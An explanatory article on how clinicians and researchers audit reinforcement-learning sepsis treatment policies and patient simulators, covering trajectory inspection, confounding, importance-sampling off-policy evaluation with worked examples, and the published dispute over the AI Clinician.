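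HIV drugs have improved since many of these patients began treatment. *Cohort Profile* (2023), which describes the database the researchers used, says that resistance was almost inevitable at some point before the introduction of modern drug combinations, which are much harder for the virus to escape. The danger of running out of effective drugs is probably smaller for someone starting treatment today, but it still matters for patients who already carry resistant virus.

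In a follow-up, *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) suggest that doctors could use forecasts of a patient's future to "guide and audit recommendations". In their example, a patient was taking a standard first combination of three drugs. An earlier model, which recommends treatments without forecasting their effects, recommended switching to a more aggressive combination after 12 months. The new model forecast that the virus would briefly reappear at that point and then become undetectable again on the same drugs, and the patient's record matched this forecast.

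The switch would have been unnecessary and could have reduced the patient's later options. A doctor who saw only the recommendation would have had little reason to question it. With the forecast as well, the doctor could have kept the first combination and checked at the next visit whether the virus had become undetectable again.

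## Simulating the patient's course to find implausible predictions

Unlike a resistance forecast, which predicts a single event, a model like the AI Clinician can predict a patient's whole course, including blood pressure, laboratory values and time of discharge, under treatment that nobody has given. No one can check this simulated course against a real outcome, but a doctor can often see that it is impossible. For instance, patients who depend on a drug to maintain their blood pressure don't leave intensive care while still receiving it.

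### How trajectory inspection works

Ji and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called trajectory inspection. They applied it to their rebuilt AI Clinician, using 20,090 intensive care admissions from the Boston hospital.

Nobody can read roll-outs for that many admissions, so the procedure starts by picking cases where a fault is likely, such as those where the policy recommends unusually aggressive treatment. In 15 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action no more than 1% of the time. The researchers compared the policy with usual practice in the ten states where doctors had chosen the recommended action least often, and chose the bypass patient's state to examine more closely.

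The researchers also looked for surprisingly good simulated outcomes. For each patient in the test data, they generated five roll-outs from the patient's starting state and compared the average reward with the real one. The gap can reach at most 200 points, when every real patient with that starting state died and every simulated one survived. Among the states with the largest gaps, they found one belonging to a man with lung cancer who had died.

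A clinician then reads the roll-outs alongside the patient's medical record. The doctors' notes are especially useful because the model was never given them. They describe why the patient came to hospital, what the surgeons did and what the family wanted.

Finally, the researchers test each suspicion on the whole dataset. A roll-out is a random draw, so one strange course may be due to chance, and a case chosen for being extreme can't show how common a fault is. Both ways of choosing cases would also miss a small error that affects every patient, such as 50 millilitres too much fluid.

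### The bypass patient

The bypass patient came to hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. After her operation, she received fluids and a vasopressor about 8 hours into her intensive care stay. At around 12 hours, radiologists noted signs of fluid in her lungs (pulmonary oedema). By 20 hours, when the roll-outs begin, her doctors had stopped both treatments or greatly reduced them. They soon removed her breathing tube, gave her diuretics to remove surplus fluid, and started beta blockers. The use of beta blockers suggests that her circulation was stable. She went home five days after the operation.

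At that point, the policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor, instead of the usual 30 millilitres and no vasopressor. This would have added fluid just as her doctors were about to remove it, and probably raised her risk of pulmonary oedema. Nothing in her readings suggested she needed help with her blood pressure.

The roll-outs were odd in other ways too. Two of the five ended within four hours, so the simulated patient left intensive care almost immediately after receiving a vasopressor. In most of the five, she left while still on the drug, although doctors would normally wean her off it and watch her for a while first.

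Her simulated blood pressure also barely responded to treatment. In one roll-out, the policy raised the vasopressor dose to 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute between hours 32 and 36, about five times the first dose, but her blood pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44. In her real record, the drug had worked within half an hour. The transition model may not have learned how vasopressors affect blood pressure.

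### Six survivors out of six

The training data help explain the recommendation. All six patients in her state who had received the recommended treatment survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. A model that compares only these percentages will recommend the treatment with 100% survival.

Six patients are too few to support that preference. The exact 95% confidence interval for six survivors out of six runs from 54% to 100%. Its lower limit is the survival probability p at which six patients in a row would survive only 2.5% of the time:

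p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.54

For the common treatment, the lower limit is about 87%. If the aggressive treatment's true survival rate were also 92%, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. One death among the six would have cut the observed rate to 83%, below the common treatment's rate.

Choosing the highest estimate makes this problem worse, because only small groups are likely to have perfect records by chance. If a treatment's true survival rate is 85%, the chance that every patient who receives it survives is 38% in a group of six, but almost zero in a group of 160. The AI Clinician discards the very rarest actions but otherwise doesn't account for sample size.

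Ji and colleagues checked whether the bypass patient's state was unusual by examining the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the action the policy recommended. On average, the data contained 6.4 examples of that action per state and 154.5 of the doctors' most common choice. The common choice involved no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states and a large dose in 49. The 100 states account for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data, so the pattern could affect many patients.

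This doesn't prove that small samples caused the high doses, and the researchers say only that the two may be linked. They suggest keeping the policy closer to what doctors do. That would probably remove many recommendations like the one for the bypass patient, but also some of the unfamiliar treatments the system was meant to discover.

### The patient with lung cancer

After the man with lung cancer collapsed, his doctors first checked for a heart attack and ruled it out. Scans showed a large mass in his right lung and a lot of fluid around it. Draining more than a litre helped quickly, and about 44 hours into the record his doctors began to reduce his vasopressors. But he still had cancer, and twelve days after the model's part of the record ended, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. He died soon afterwards.

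In all five roll-outs, the patient was alive after 90 days. The policy had given him restrained amounts of fluid and vasopressor, which would not have treated his tumour. The model apparently had no information about his cancer. Its reward also counted only survival, though his doctors may already have been considering his comfort.

His death is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the researchers chose his case knowing that he had died. Even a perfect model would produce some cases like this. If 90% of patients in a given clinical state survive, five roll-outs from that state will all end in survival 59% of the time, even though one in ten real patients will die.

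The short length of his roll-outs is more suspicious. Two ended after four hours and another after 12 hours, while the average intensive care stay is 3.3 days. The bypass patient's roll-outs had also ended early, so the researchers looked for a common cause.

### Why simulated patients left too soon

They began by simulating patients under the doctors' own treatment choices instead of the learned policy. The transition model and the doctors' choices both come from the training data, so these roll-outs should last about as long as the real records. The roll-outs were still too short, so the learned policy can't be the only cause.

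The likely explanation is how the developers handled long stays. Each record stops after 20 four-hour steps. If a patient was still in intensive care at that point, the developers' code added a transition straight to the patient's 90-day outcome, survival or death. In the data, this looks the same as leaving intensive care at step 20.

The model doesn't track how many steps have passed, so it can't learn that these endings happen only at step 20. Suppose all patients stay longer than 20 steps and remain in the same state. Each record contains 20 transitions, the last of which is an ending, so the model learns a 5% chance of leaving at every step. In its roll-outs, about 62% of patients will leave before step 20, although none of the real patients did.

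An auditor could easily miss this fault. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues had compared the average lengths of real and simulated courses, but averages can be similar even when the distributions differ. The real lengths clustered around a middle value, while the simulated courses were most often short, and longer ones were steadily rarer.

The researchers also counted how many survivors were on a vasopressor at the end of their course. A "large" dose here is one in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

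| | On any vasopressor at the end | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Real survivors | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Real survivors whose records stopped at step 20 | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated survivors under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Four-hour steps could explain some of the real cases. The model records the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so a patient who needed the drug for only the first 20 minutes appears to have been on it for all four hours. The cut-off at step 20 adds patients who were still being treated. The learned policy makes the problem worse by giving vasopressors far more often than doctors do. Ji and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed.

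*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer sepsis system that still uses four-hour steps and the same grid of 25 actions. Unlike the AI Clinician's table, its simulator takes account of the patient's earlier states and treatments.

### Realistic courses with the wrong treatment effects

Trajectory inspection relies on spotting simulated courses that look wrong, but newer simulators, often called digital twins, produce far more convincing ones. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) defines a clinical digital twin as a virtual representation of a patient, organ, procedure or care system that developers update with data from the real one and use to inform decisions.

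Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained such a model on the records of 127,332 intensive care patients in Massachusetts. It treats a patient's record as a sequence of events and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. To forecast an outcome, the model generates 50 possible futures for the patient and counts how many include that outcome. Across 19 forecasting tasks, it was as accurate as the best of 144 models trained specifically for those tasks.

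Its simulated patients were also realistic. The researchers compared the kinds of event in a patient's real next 24 hours with those in a generated version. The average overlap was 0.526 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Two generated versions for the same patient overlapped by 0.522, so the real future was about as similar to a simulated one as two simulated ones were to each other. The overlap with a future generated for a different patient was only 0.278.

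The researchers then wrote treatments into the record and measured how the forecasts changed.

| Treatment added | What should happen | Change in the forecast probability |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, for high potassium | Potassium more likely to be below 5.5 mmol/L | +1.8 percentage points |
| Potassium chloride, for high potassium | Potassium less likely to be below 5.5 mmol/L | +1.3 points |
| Norepinephrine, for low blood pressure | Blood pressure more likely to reach an adequate level | −1.4 points |
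| Insulin, for high potassium | Low blood sugar more likely, as a side effect | +3.1 points |

Potassium chloride raises potassium and insulin lowers it, but the model forecast almost the same benefit from each. It also forecast that norepinephrine, a standard vasopressor, would make low blood pressure slightly less likely to recover. For a ventilated patient with low blood oxygen, it forecast that turning down the oxygen supply would raise blood oxygen as much as turning it up.

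The probable cause is confounding by indication, a bias that arises because sicker patients get different treatment. Doctors start norepinephrine when blood pressure is low and isn't recovering, so a model trained on their records can learn that an order for it is a bad sign. Predictions of side effects are less prone to this bias because doctors rarely give a drug for its side effects. The model predicted all four side effects the researchers tested.

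Lyu and colleagues considered whether orders had instead skewed the forecasts by changing how often staff measured something, since the forecasts counted only simulated futures that contained a measurement. This might partly explain a similar result for blood sugar, but not the oxygen result, because nearly every simulated future included an oxygen reading. They also added an order for pantoprazole, a drug for preventing stomach ulcers that shouldn't affect any of these readings within hours. It hardly changed the forecasts, so the model wasn't treating every order as a sign of illness.

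A clinician would struggle to find this fault by reading roll-outs. Blood pressure sometimes stays low for an hour after a patient starts norepinephrine, so a simulated course that shows this looks normal. The error is a shift of 1.4 percentage points in the wrong direction, visible only across many simulated patients. Auditors therefore need to compare roll-outs under the right treatment, the opposite treatment and an inert one, as well as read individual courses.

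Simulations can also be compared with randomised trials. In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated patients with COVID-19, with a rate ratio of 0.64. When Lyu and colleagues imitated the trial with simulated patients, the risk ratio was 0.95. The model's results were closer to those of ROSE, a trial in which a muscle-relaxing drug did not change mortality. But no single order changed the model's forecasts of death by more than 2.5 percentage points in either imitation, so it would probably have matched any trial that found no effect.

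### How much the records reveal about treatment

The weakness may lie in hospital records more than in any particular model. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tested whether knowing a patient's treatment helps predict how sepsis will progress. Using hourly data from 33,779 patients, they trained 81 models to predict changes in three measures of severity over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Only some models learned from the doses that doctors went on to give.

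Models trained with the doses predicted about as well as models trained without them. The researchers also gave the models false doses, either setting them all to zero or shuffling them between patients. Across true, zero and shuffled doses, the typical error varied by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the severity measures and 0.1 for the third.

The researchers could not predict doses well from patients' states, especially doses of fluids, which suggests that doctors treat similar patients differently. So the reason is probably not that a patient's state already reveals the dose. Perhaps a range of doses works about equally well, or the differences between patients' outcomes come from things that nobody recorded. The researchers also acknowledge that their method of filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike than they were, or that their models may have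 failed to make good use of the doses.

If many doses work equally well, a dosing policy may have little to improve, but if the models failed to use the doses, a better model might find an effect. Either way, a roll-out from a model like these mostly reflects how patients in that condition usually fare, regardless of the treatment shown on the screen. An auditor can check for this by shuffling the doses and seeing whether the roll-outs change.

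Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, created data in which the treatment effects were known. They took real intensive care records, replaced the treatments with simulated doses and added responses of a size they had chosen. They then used 16 standard methods to predict each patient's response to a course of treatment that no patient in the data had received, and none did better than assuming that the treatment had no effect.

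How often staff measure a variable also affects whether a model can learn how it responds to treatment. In a sample of 400 stays, the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, but creatinine, a marker of kidney function, changed in only 4%. Even models trained directly on the true effects could recover the responses in heart rate but not in creatinine. A roll-out that predicts the effect of fluids on the kidneys may therefore have very little evidence to support it.

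One method recovered part of the effects from the same records after the researchers gave it a description of how the simulated responses worked, including their general form. This suggests that knowledge from pharmacology or trials could help where records alone fall short, though real drugs don't come with a correct description of their effects. The digital twin in the same study improved its forecasts of vital signs as each patient's new measurements arrived, so a twin may be useful for predicting a patient's course before anyone can trust it to compare treatments.

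*Organ-Agents* (2025) checks its simulator against real patients. The researchers took people with sepsis who had received early fluids, simulated their course with delayed fluids, and compared the results with those of similar people who had actually received fluids late. They also did the reverse, and report that the simulator performed well. But this comparison can't detect differences that the records omit. If doctors gave early fluids to patients who looked sicker at the bedside, both the simulation and the matched patients could be misleading in the same way.

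### Averages over long roll-outs

Errors can also build up over a simulated stay because each predicted state is the starting point for the next. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 simulations of up to 14 days for each of 670 patients. The simulated stays averaged 2.92 days, close to the real average of 2.80 days.

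The simulation was less accurate about events within those stays. Over 14 days, 44.2% of simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 29.7% of real ones. The figures for circulatory support, which includes vasopressors, were 42.7% and 27.3%. Fewer simulated patients died in intensive care (5.3% versus 7.6%).

The researchers built this simulator to help hospitals plan beds and staffing. It may be good enough for estimating how many beds a unit will fill, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether one patient needs a vasopressor. An auditor should compare simulated and real patients on the events the recommendation concerns, at several points in the stay.

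### Surprising advice that may be right

A recommendation can look strange because usual practice is wrong. *EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example from sepsis, where doctors disagree about using corticosteroids to suppress inflammation. The paper's system simulates a patient under several treatments and recommends the one with the best predicted result. When set to reduce deaths, it recommended steroids more often than doctors had prescribed them. A conventional reinforcement learning system trained on the same patients recommended them less often.

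A review of randomised trials found that steroids probably reduce deaths from sepsis, so the unusual advice to give extra steroids has better evidence behind it than the more conservative advice. The procedure for picking aggressive treatments might still flag the extra steroids as a fault, which is why the step after choosing a case is to investigate it rather than reject the recommendation.

The system's reasons for favouring steroids look less sound. The researchers added increasing numbers of doses to the records of very ill patients and predicted their risk of death.

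| Doses added over 24 hours | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of death with steroids | 38% | 41% | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Predicted risk of death with vasopressors | 49% | 58% | 73% | 62% | 52% |

Twenty doses of steroid cut the predicted risk by about two thirds, a much larger benefit than dexamethasone had in RECOVERY. Few real patients can have received 20 doses in a day, so the simulator is probably extrapolating from very little data. The vasopressor figures rise and then fall, which also makes little clinical sense, although confounding by indication could explain the rise. The recommendation to use more steroids may be right, but these predictions add little to the trial evidence for it.

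Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may be unreliable for treatments that are rare in its data. To test whether their system was merely exploiting the simulator's errors, they planned treatments with a version saved partway through training and scored them with a later version. The system still did well, but both versions learned from the same records, so a confounded treatment effect could easily appear in both.

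### When the policy has no transition model

Policies trained with model-free reinforcement learning can't produce roll-outs, because the software learns the value of each treatment directly from past records and never predicts the patient's next state. An auditor can still list the policy's rarest and most aggressive recommendations and read the charts of patients who would have received them.

An auditor could run the policy in a separate simulator, but an implausible result could then be the fault of either one. If a simulated patient went home on a high vasopressor dose, the policy might have chosen badly or the simulator might have simulated the discharge too early. Running the doctors' own choices through the same simulator, as Ji and colleagues did, would help to tell these errors apart.

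A simulator can also make every course look reasonable by design. Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, limit how far their simulated patients can change in one step:

next state = present state + 0.05 × tanh(predicted change)

Each reading lies between 0 and 1, and the tanh function always gives a number between −1 and 1, so no reading can move by more than 0.05 per step. This limit keeps long roll-outs stable, but it also prevents the model from simulating a sudden collapse. A clinician who found the smooth courses plausible would be judging the effect of the limit as much as the model.

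The researchers scored their treatment policy inside this simulator. On data from 587 patients with ovarian cancer, it averaged a total reward of 33.26, compared with 14.06 for the next best method. In the real data, a treatment earned 1 if the patient became tumour-free and 0 otherwise. If the simulator used the same scale, a score of 33.26 would require at least 41 successful treatments in a row, given the discount on later rewards. The real patients averaged about four treatment events each. Trajectory inspection would be a good way to find out what happened in these roll-outs.

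Giving the recommending system a simulator doesn't reliably help either. Wu and colleagues let three general-purpose language models, since overtaken by newer ones, simulate a sepsis patient's response before choosing a dose. With the simulator, Gemini-3-Flash followed treatment guidelines less often (93.6%, down from 96.4%) and gave too little treatment more often (1.9%, up from 1.2%). OpenAI's o3 followed guidelines slightly more often but also overdosed slightly more often (1.7%, up from 1.6%).

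The researchers found that the language models sometimes chose a dose because it improved the next few readings, even though it led to a worse result later. They then trained a model specifically to use the simulator, and it did better. Doctors looking at a roll-out might be tempted to make the same mistake, since a rise in blood pressure over the next four hours is easier to see than harm to the kidneys three days later.

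### What clinicians have been asked to judge

Several groups have shown simulated patients to clinicians, mostly to ask whether the patients look real. In *InterGenEHR+* (2026), four clinicians rated generated courses of patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Their average scores ranged from 3.68 to 4.20 out of 5 on questions such as whether the course was physiologically possible. In *Building an Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Digital Twin Using High-Resolution Patient Data*, 21 clinicians rated the realism of simulated patients during virtual reality training.

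Realism may be enough for training. *Development and usability testing of a patient digital twin for critical care* describes a teaching simulator built from 70 rules that experts wrote and refined, so an instructor who disagrees with a response can look up the rule behind it. For choosing a treatment, realism ratings have the same limitation as any single roll-out, because TWICE could produce a believable patient and still get the direction of norepinephrine's effect wrong.

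Clinicians can also judge the recommendation itself, without a simulated course. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a plan to test whether clinicians can tell a system's treatment recommendations from real clinicians' decisions. If they couldn't, the system would be unlikely to make bizarre recommendations like the one for the bypass patient. But a system could pass this test by copying clinicians' ordinary mistakes, or fail it because it recommended better treatment than clinicians chose.

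Qin and colleagues report that experts in gynaecological cancer reviewed their system's reports and found the recommendations generally plausible, but they don't say how many experts took part. They present five patients for whom the system recommended the same class of treatment that the patient had received. Two of the five still had a tumour or had a recurrence, according to their records, so agreeing with the original doctors is weak evidence that the advice was good. In the experiments, another model stood in for the expert whose opinion the system requested in uncertain cases.

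None of these evaluations tested whether seeing the patient's predicted course helps doctors reject a bad recommendation. An experiment could show some doctors the recommendation alone and others the recommendation with the predicted course, and include cases where the course contains a visible fault. The results with heat maps suggest that doctors might miss the fault.

Comparing predictions with what happened to real patients is more informative than asking whether the predictions look realistic. *Development and verification of a digital twin patient model* reports a test of a sepsis simulator during patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. The researchers compared the simulator's predicted response to a treatment with the patient's actual response. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.41 for the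 primary response and 0.65 for secondary responses.

Those figures are only fair to good, and they cover one treatment at a time. But the researchers could trace 50 of the errors to mistakes in the computer code, 29 to the experts' rules and seven to timing. Developers can correct a line of code or a rule once they know which one is wrong. Finding the source of an error is much harder in a model like TWICE, which has 79 million parameters.

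## Estimating from past records whether following the model would help

A hospital considering a treatment model wants to know whether more patients would survive if doctors followed it. The hospital has thousands of past records, but they show what happened under the doctors' own decisions. A record is direct evidence about the model only if the doctor did what the model recommends at every step. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from these records how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the model.

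### Reweighting past patients

A common method, importance sampling, counts some patients more than others so that the records resemble those the new policy would have produced. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 80 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other 20, and the new policy would give each drug to half of them. Each drug A patient then counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 patients and each drug B patient as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 patients, so each group counts as 50 patients.

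A stay with several decisions needs one ratio per decision, and the patient's weight is their product:

w = ∏ P_new(aₜ | sₜ) / P_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the treatment on record at step t and sₜ is the patient's state. The top of each fraction is the new policy's probability of choosing that treatment, and the bottom is the doctors' probability. *Weighted* importance sampling then takes the weighted mean of the rewards:

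estimate = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here is an invented example with five patients, using the AI Clinician's rewards for survival and death.

| Patient | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +100 | +800 |
| 2 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| 5 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **+600** |

The estimate is 600/10 = +60, which corresponds to 80% survival, although four of the five patients died. Patient 1 could get a weight of 8 (2 × 2 × 2) if, at each of three decisions, the new policy would always choose the recorded treatment and doctors chose it half the time. Patient 5 received a treatment the new policy would never give, so that death doesn't count against the policy.

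The effective sample size shows how fragile this result is:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10² / (64 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 100/65.5 ≈ 1.5

With equal weights it would be 5. At 1.5, the estimate depends almost entirely on patient 1. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been −100.

Unweighted importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight. Here that gives 600/5 = +120, which is impossible because the highest reward is 100. The unweighted method is right on average over many datasets but can be very wrong in any one of them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried it on sepsis records and got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The weighted method introduces some bias but always stays within the range, so its estimates look more believable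 even when they depend on just as few patients.

An auditor has to estimate the probability of each decision the doctors made, and errors in these estimates multiply. If the auditor underestimates each probability by 10% over 13 decisions, the weight given to that patient's record is almost four times too high.

### How few patients count

The sepsis policy that Gottesman and colleagues tested in 2018 used 750 states and 25 actions, as the AI Clinician did. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. The effective sample size from the formula above can't exceed that number and is usually lower. These patients' records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 overall.

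When a policy recommends a single action for each decision, one disagreement excludes the patient, so long stays drop out. If doctors matched the policy in 70% of decisions, and each decision were independent, only about 1% of stays with 13 decisions would match throughout. Even with a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 of the 3,855 patients remained.

In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from past records will be most reliable for refining existing practice. This is a problem for a system meant to find better treatments than the usual ones, because the records contain less evidence about its advice the further that advice departs from practice.

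Developers can avoid discarding patients by running roll-outs and averaging their rewards, but the estimate then depends on the transition model. In the 2018 study, the doctors' results scored about 30 points after discounting, and a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50 if stays kept their usual length. The learned policy scored about 70 in the roll-outs. To reach that, every patient would have to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

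The learned policy appeared better than the doctors' under one method that combines a model with importance weights, but the advantage disappeared under a method that used weights alone. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset and found that algorithms' performance could vary significantly with the evaluation measure and how researchers set up the problem. An estimate from a single method is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the developers chose the method after seeing the results.

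The policy itself can also be unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A good estimate for one policy therefore does not show that another policy, learned by the same code from the same data, would also perform well.

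### Why giving no drug can look best

More records would reduce the problem of small samples, but not confounding by severity, in which sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often. The table below gives invented data for 200 patients whom a model places in the same state. Doctors at the bedside could see that half of them were sicker, but nobody recorded this.

| | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
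|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less sick patients | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| **All patients** | **67 of 100 (67%)** | **82 of 100 (82%)** |

The drug helps both groups, yet patients who received it did worse overall. Suppose an auditor evaluates a policy of never giving it. Half of the patients received the drug, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate is 82%, compared with 74.5% under the doctors' decisions. Never giving the drug would actually lower survival to 70%.

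If the records did show who was sicker, the weights for untreated patients would be 5 for those who were sicker and 1.25 for those who were less sick, giving the correct estimate of 70%. The method works if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and survival, but no statistical test can confirm that they do. Software can also lose information about severity when it compresses a patient's history into one of a few hundred states.

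When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated policies on real sepsis records using importance weights alone, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform all the others, because the estimate for that policy counted only patients well enough to have received neither.

Confounding affects what a policy learns as well as how it scores. The researchers noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, also found a bias against aggressive treatment. The dose recommended for the bypass patient was instead too aggressive,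 and one policy can make both errors in different patient states.

A simpler check has the same weakness. Researchers plot patients' mortality against the gap between the dose they received and the dose the policy recommends. The plot is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap is zero. This pattern does not establish that following the policy saves lives, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three curves apart. Most of the policy's possible doses were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a large gap usually meant the patient had received a lot of the drug and was probably very ill.

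### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's developers estimated, using weighted importance sampling, that its policy would outperform doctors. They repeated the process 500 times, building a new model and policy each time, and plotted the results beside those for a policy of giving no drugs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019) pointed out that the no-drug policy also beat the doctors in most of the 500 repetitions. They considered this implausible for patients with sepsis and took it as a sign of a problem with the model or the evaluation.

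Their explanation was that the method does not grade the AI Clinician on difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. If the AI Clinician would have treated that patient differently, the patient has almost no weight in its score. A policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the patients most likely to die.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who all received both fluids and vasopressors, with one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. About 40% of these patients died, and the estimated value of the best learned policy corresponded to a death rate of about 30%. Yet the policy recommended no treatment for one patient over a 15-hour period, even though the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of it.

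Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy's score was meaningless, because weighted importance sampling evaluates that policy only on the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. It recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors give, so it is further from the no-drug policy than doctors' practice is. They argued that if a bias towards healthy, untreated patients had driven the results, the system would mostly have recommended no treatment.

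They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a small part of the data. By including only patients who had received both drugs, the critics had left out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. Jeter's example patient was also unusual, since the doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose.

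The developers are right that the re-creation can't show what the AI Clinician itself would recommend. The critics also confuse how the system learns with how it is scored when they suggest that the weights led it to avoid treating the sickest patients. The AI Clinician learns from its transition model, so the weights mainly distort its score.

But the reply doesn't make the score reliable. It accepts that the method can make a policy look good by changing which patients count, and this can happen to any policy, not just one that gives no drugs. The patients who match the AI Clinician's recommendations could be unusually healthy in some other way. A better defence would report how many patients had substantial weights, how ill they were and how long they stayed. The developers write that "little inference can be drawn" where the two policies differ, and those are the cases where a doctor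 would want advice.

They also conceded that the U-shaped plots in their original work averaged the dose gap over a patient's whole stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended and later a litre less appeared to have followed it perfectly. The reply includes a new plot that adds up the gaps regardless of direction, which stops them from cancelling out but does not remove the confounding.

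### Replaying a real patient's course

A clinician cannot check a single overall score for a new policy, so Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, break the score down by patient. Their method simulates what would have happened to each patient under the new policy, so that a doctor can compare the simulated course with the real one and with the chart.

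Unlike an ordinary roll-out, this method tries to hold constant the chance factors that affected the real patient. At each step, the model scores every possible next state by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability, and the patient moves to the state with the highest score. The software draws random numbers that would have produced the real patient's move. It then reuses those numbers with the probabilities under the new treatment to find which state scores highest.

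Suppose a patient's condition stayed the same after treatment, and the model gives these probabilities.

| | Improves | Stays the same | Worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment on record | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| New policy's treatment | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The new treatment makes improvement more likely relative to staying the same, and worsening less likely, so this patient might have improved under it but could not have worsened. An ordinary roll-out would still have a 10% chance of showing the patient worsening.

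The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, whose simulated doctors followed a nearly ideal policy. The researchers hid blood sugar and diabetes from the model that learned from the patients' records. The learned policy was much worse than the doctors', but weighted importance sampling and ordinary roll-outs both rated it better. So did the average of the new simulations, which relied on the same faulty model.

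The individual comparisons were more useful. In 10% of cases, the real patient died but the model predicted that they would most likely have gone home under the new policy. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients usually go home if their other three vital signs are normal and treatment stops. A doctor with the full chart could see the low blood sugar and reject the prediction.

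These simulated courses are useful for choosing which charts to read, and a strange one may reveal a flaw, but they can't establish that the policy would have saved a particular patient. Different assumptions about chance can fit the same records equally well and give different answers about what would have happened to that patient, and no data can show which assumption is right.

### Finding the records that matter most

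An auditor can also look for the records that most affect the estimate. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) defines a record's influence as the change in the estimate when that record is removed, divided by the size of the original estimate. In the five-patient example, removing patient 1 changes the estimate from +60 to −100, an influence of 160/60, or 267%. Removing patient 2 instead raises the estimate to about +78, an influence of 30%.

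The researchers mostly measure the influence of single transitions, meaning one step of a patient's stay, and use a method that estimates each treatment's value from similar patients. If no transition has an influence above a chosen threshold, such as 5%, the estimate at least doesn't depend heavily on any one record. A clinician reviews any transition above the threshold and judges whether it is typical. Sometimes an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy recommends next. The data then can't support an evaluation, even if the clinician judges the transition typical.

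One study looked for the records that most influenced such an estimate, using 6,863 transitions from 346 intensive care stays of patients with low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar states. Six transitions exceeded the threshold for influence, and one had an influence of 29%. In that transition, the patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody gave treatment. The patient was alert and passing normal amounts of urine, and readings before and after were stable. An intensive care doctor concluded that the low reading was an error or a brief, harmless dip. When the researchers replaced it with the previous normal value, the transition no longer stood out.

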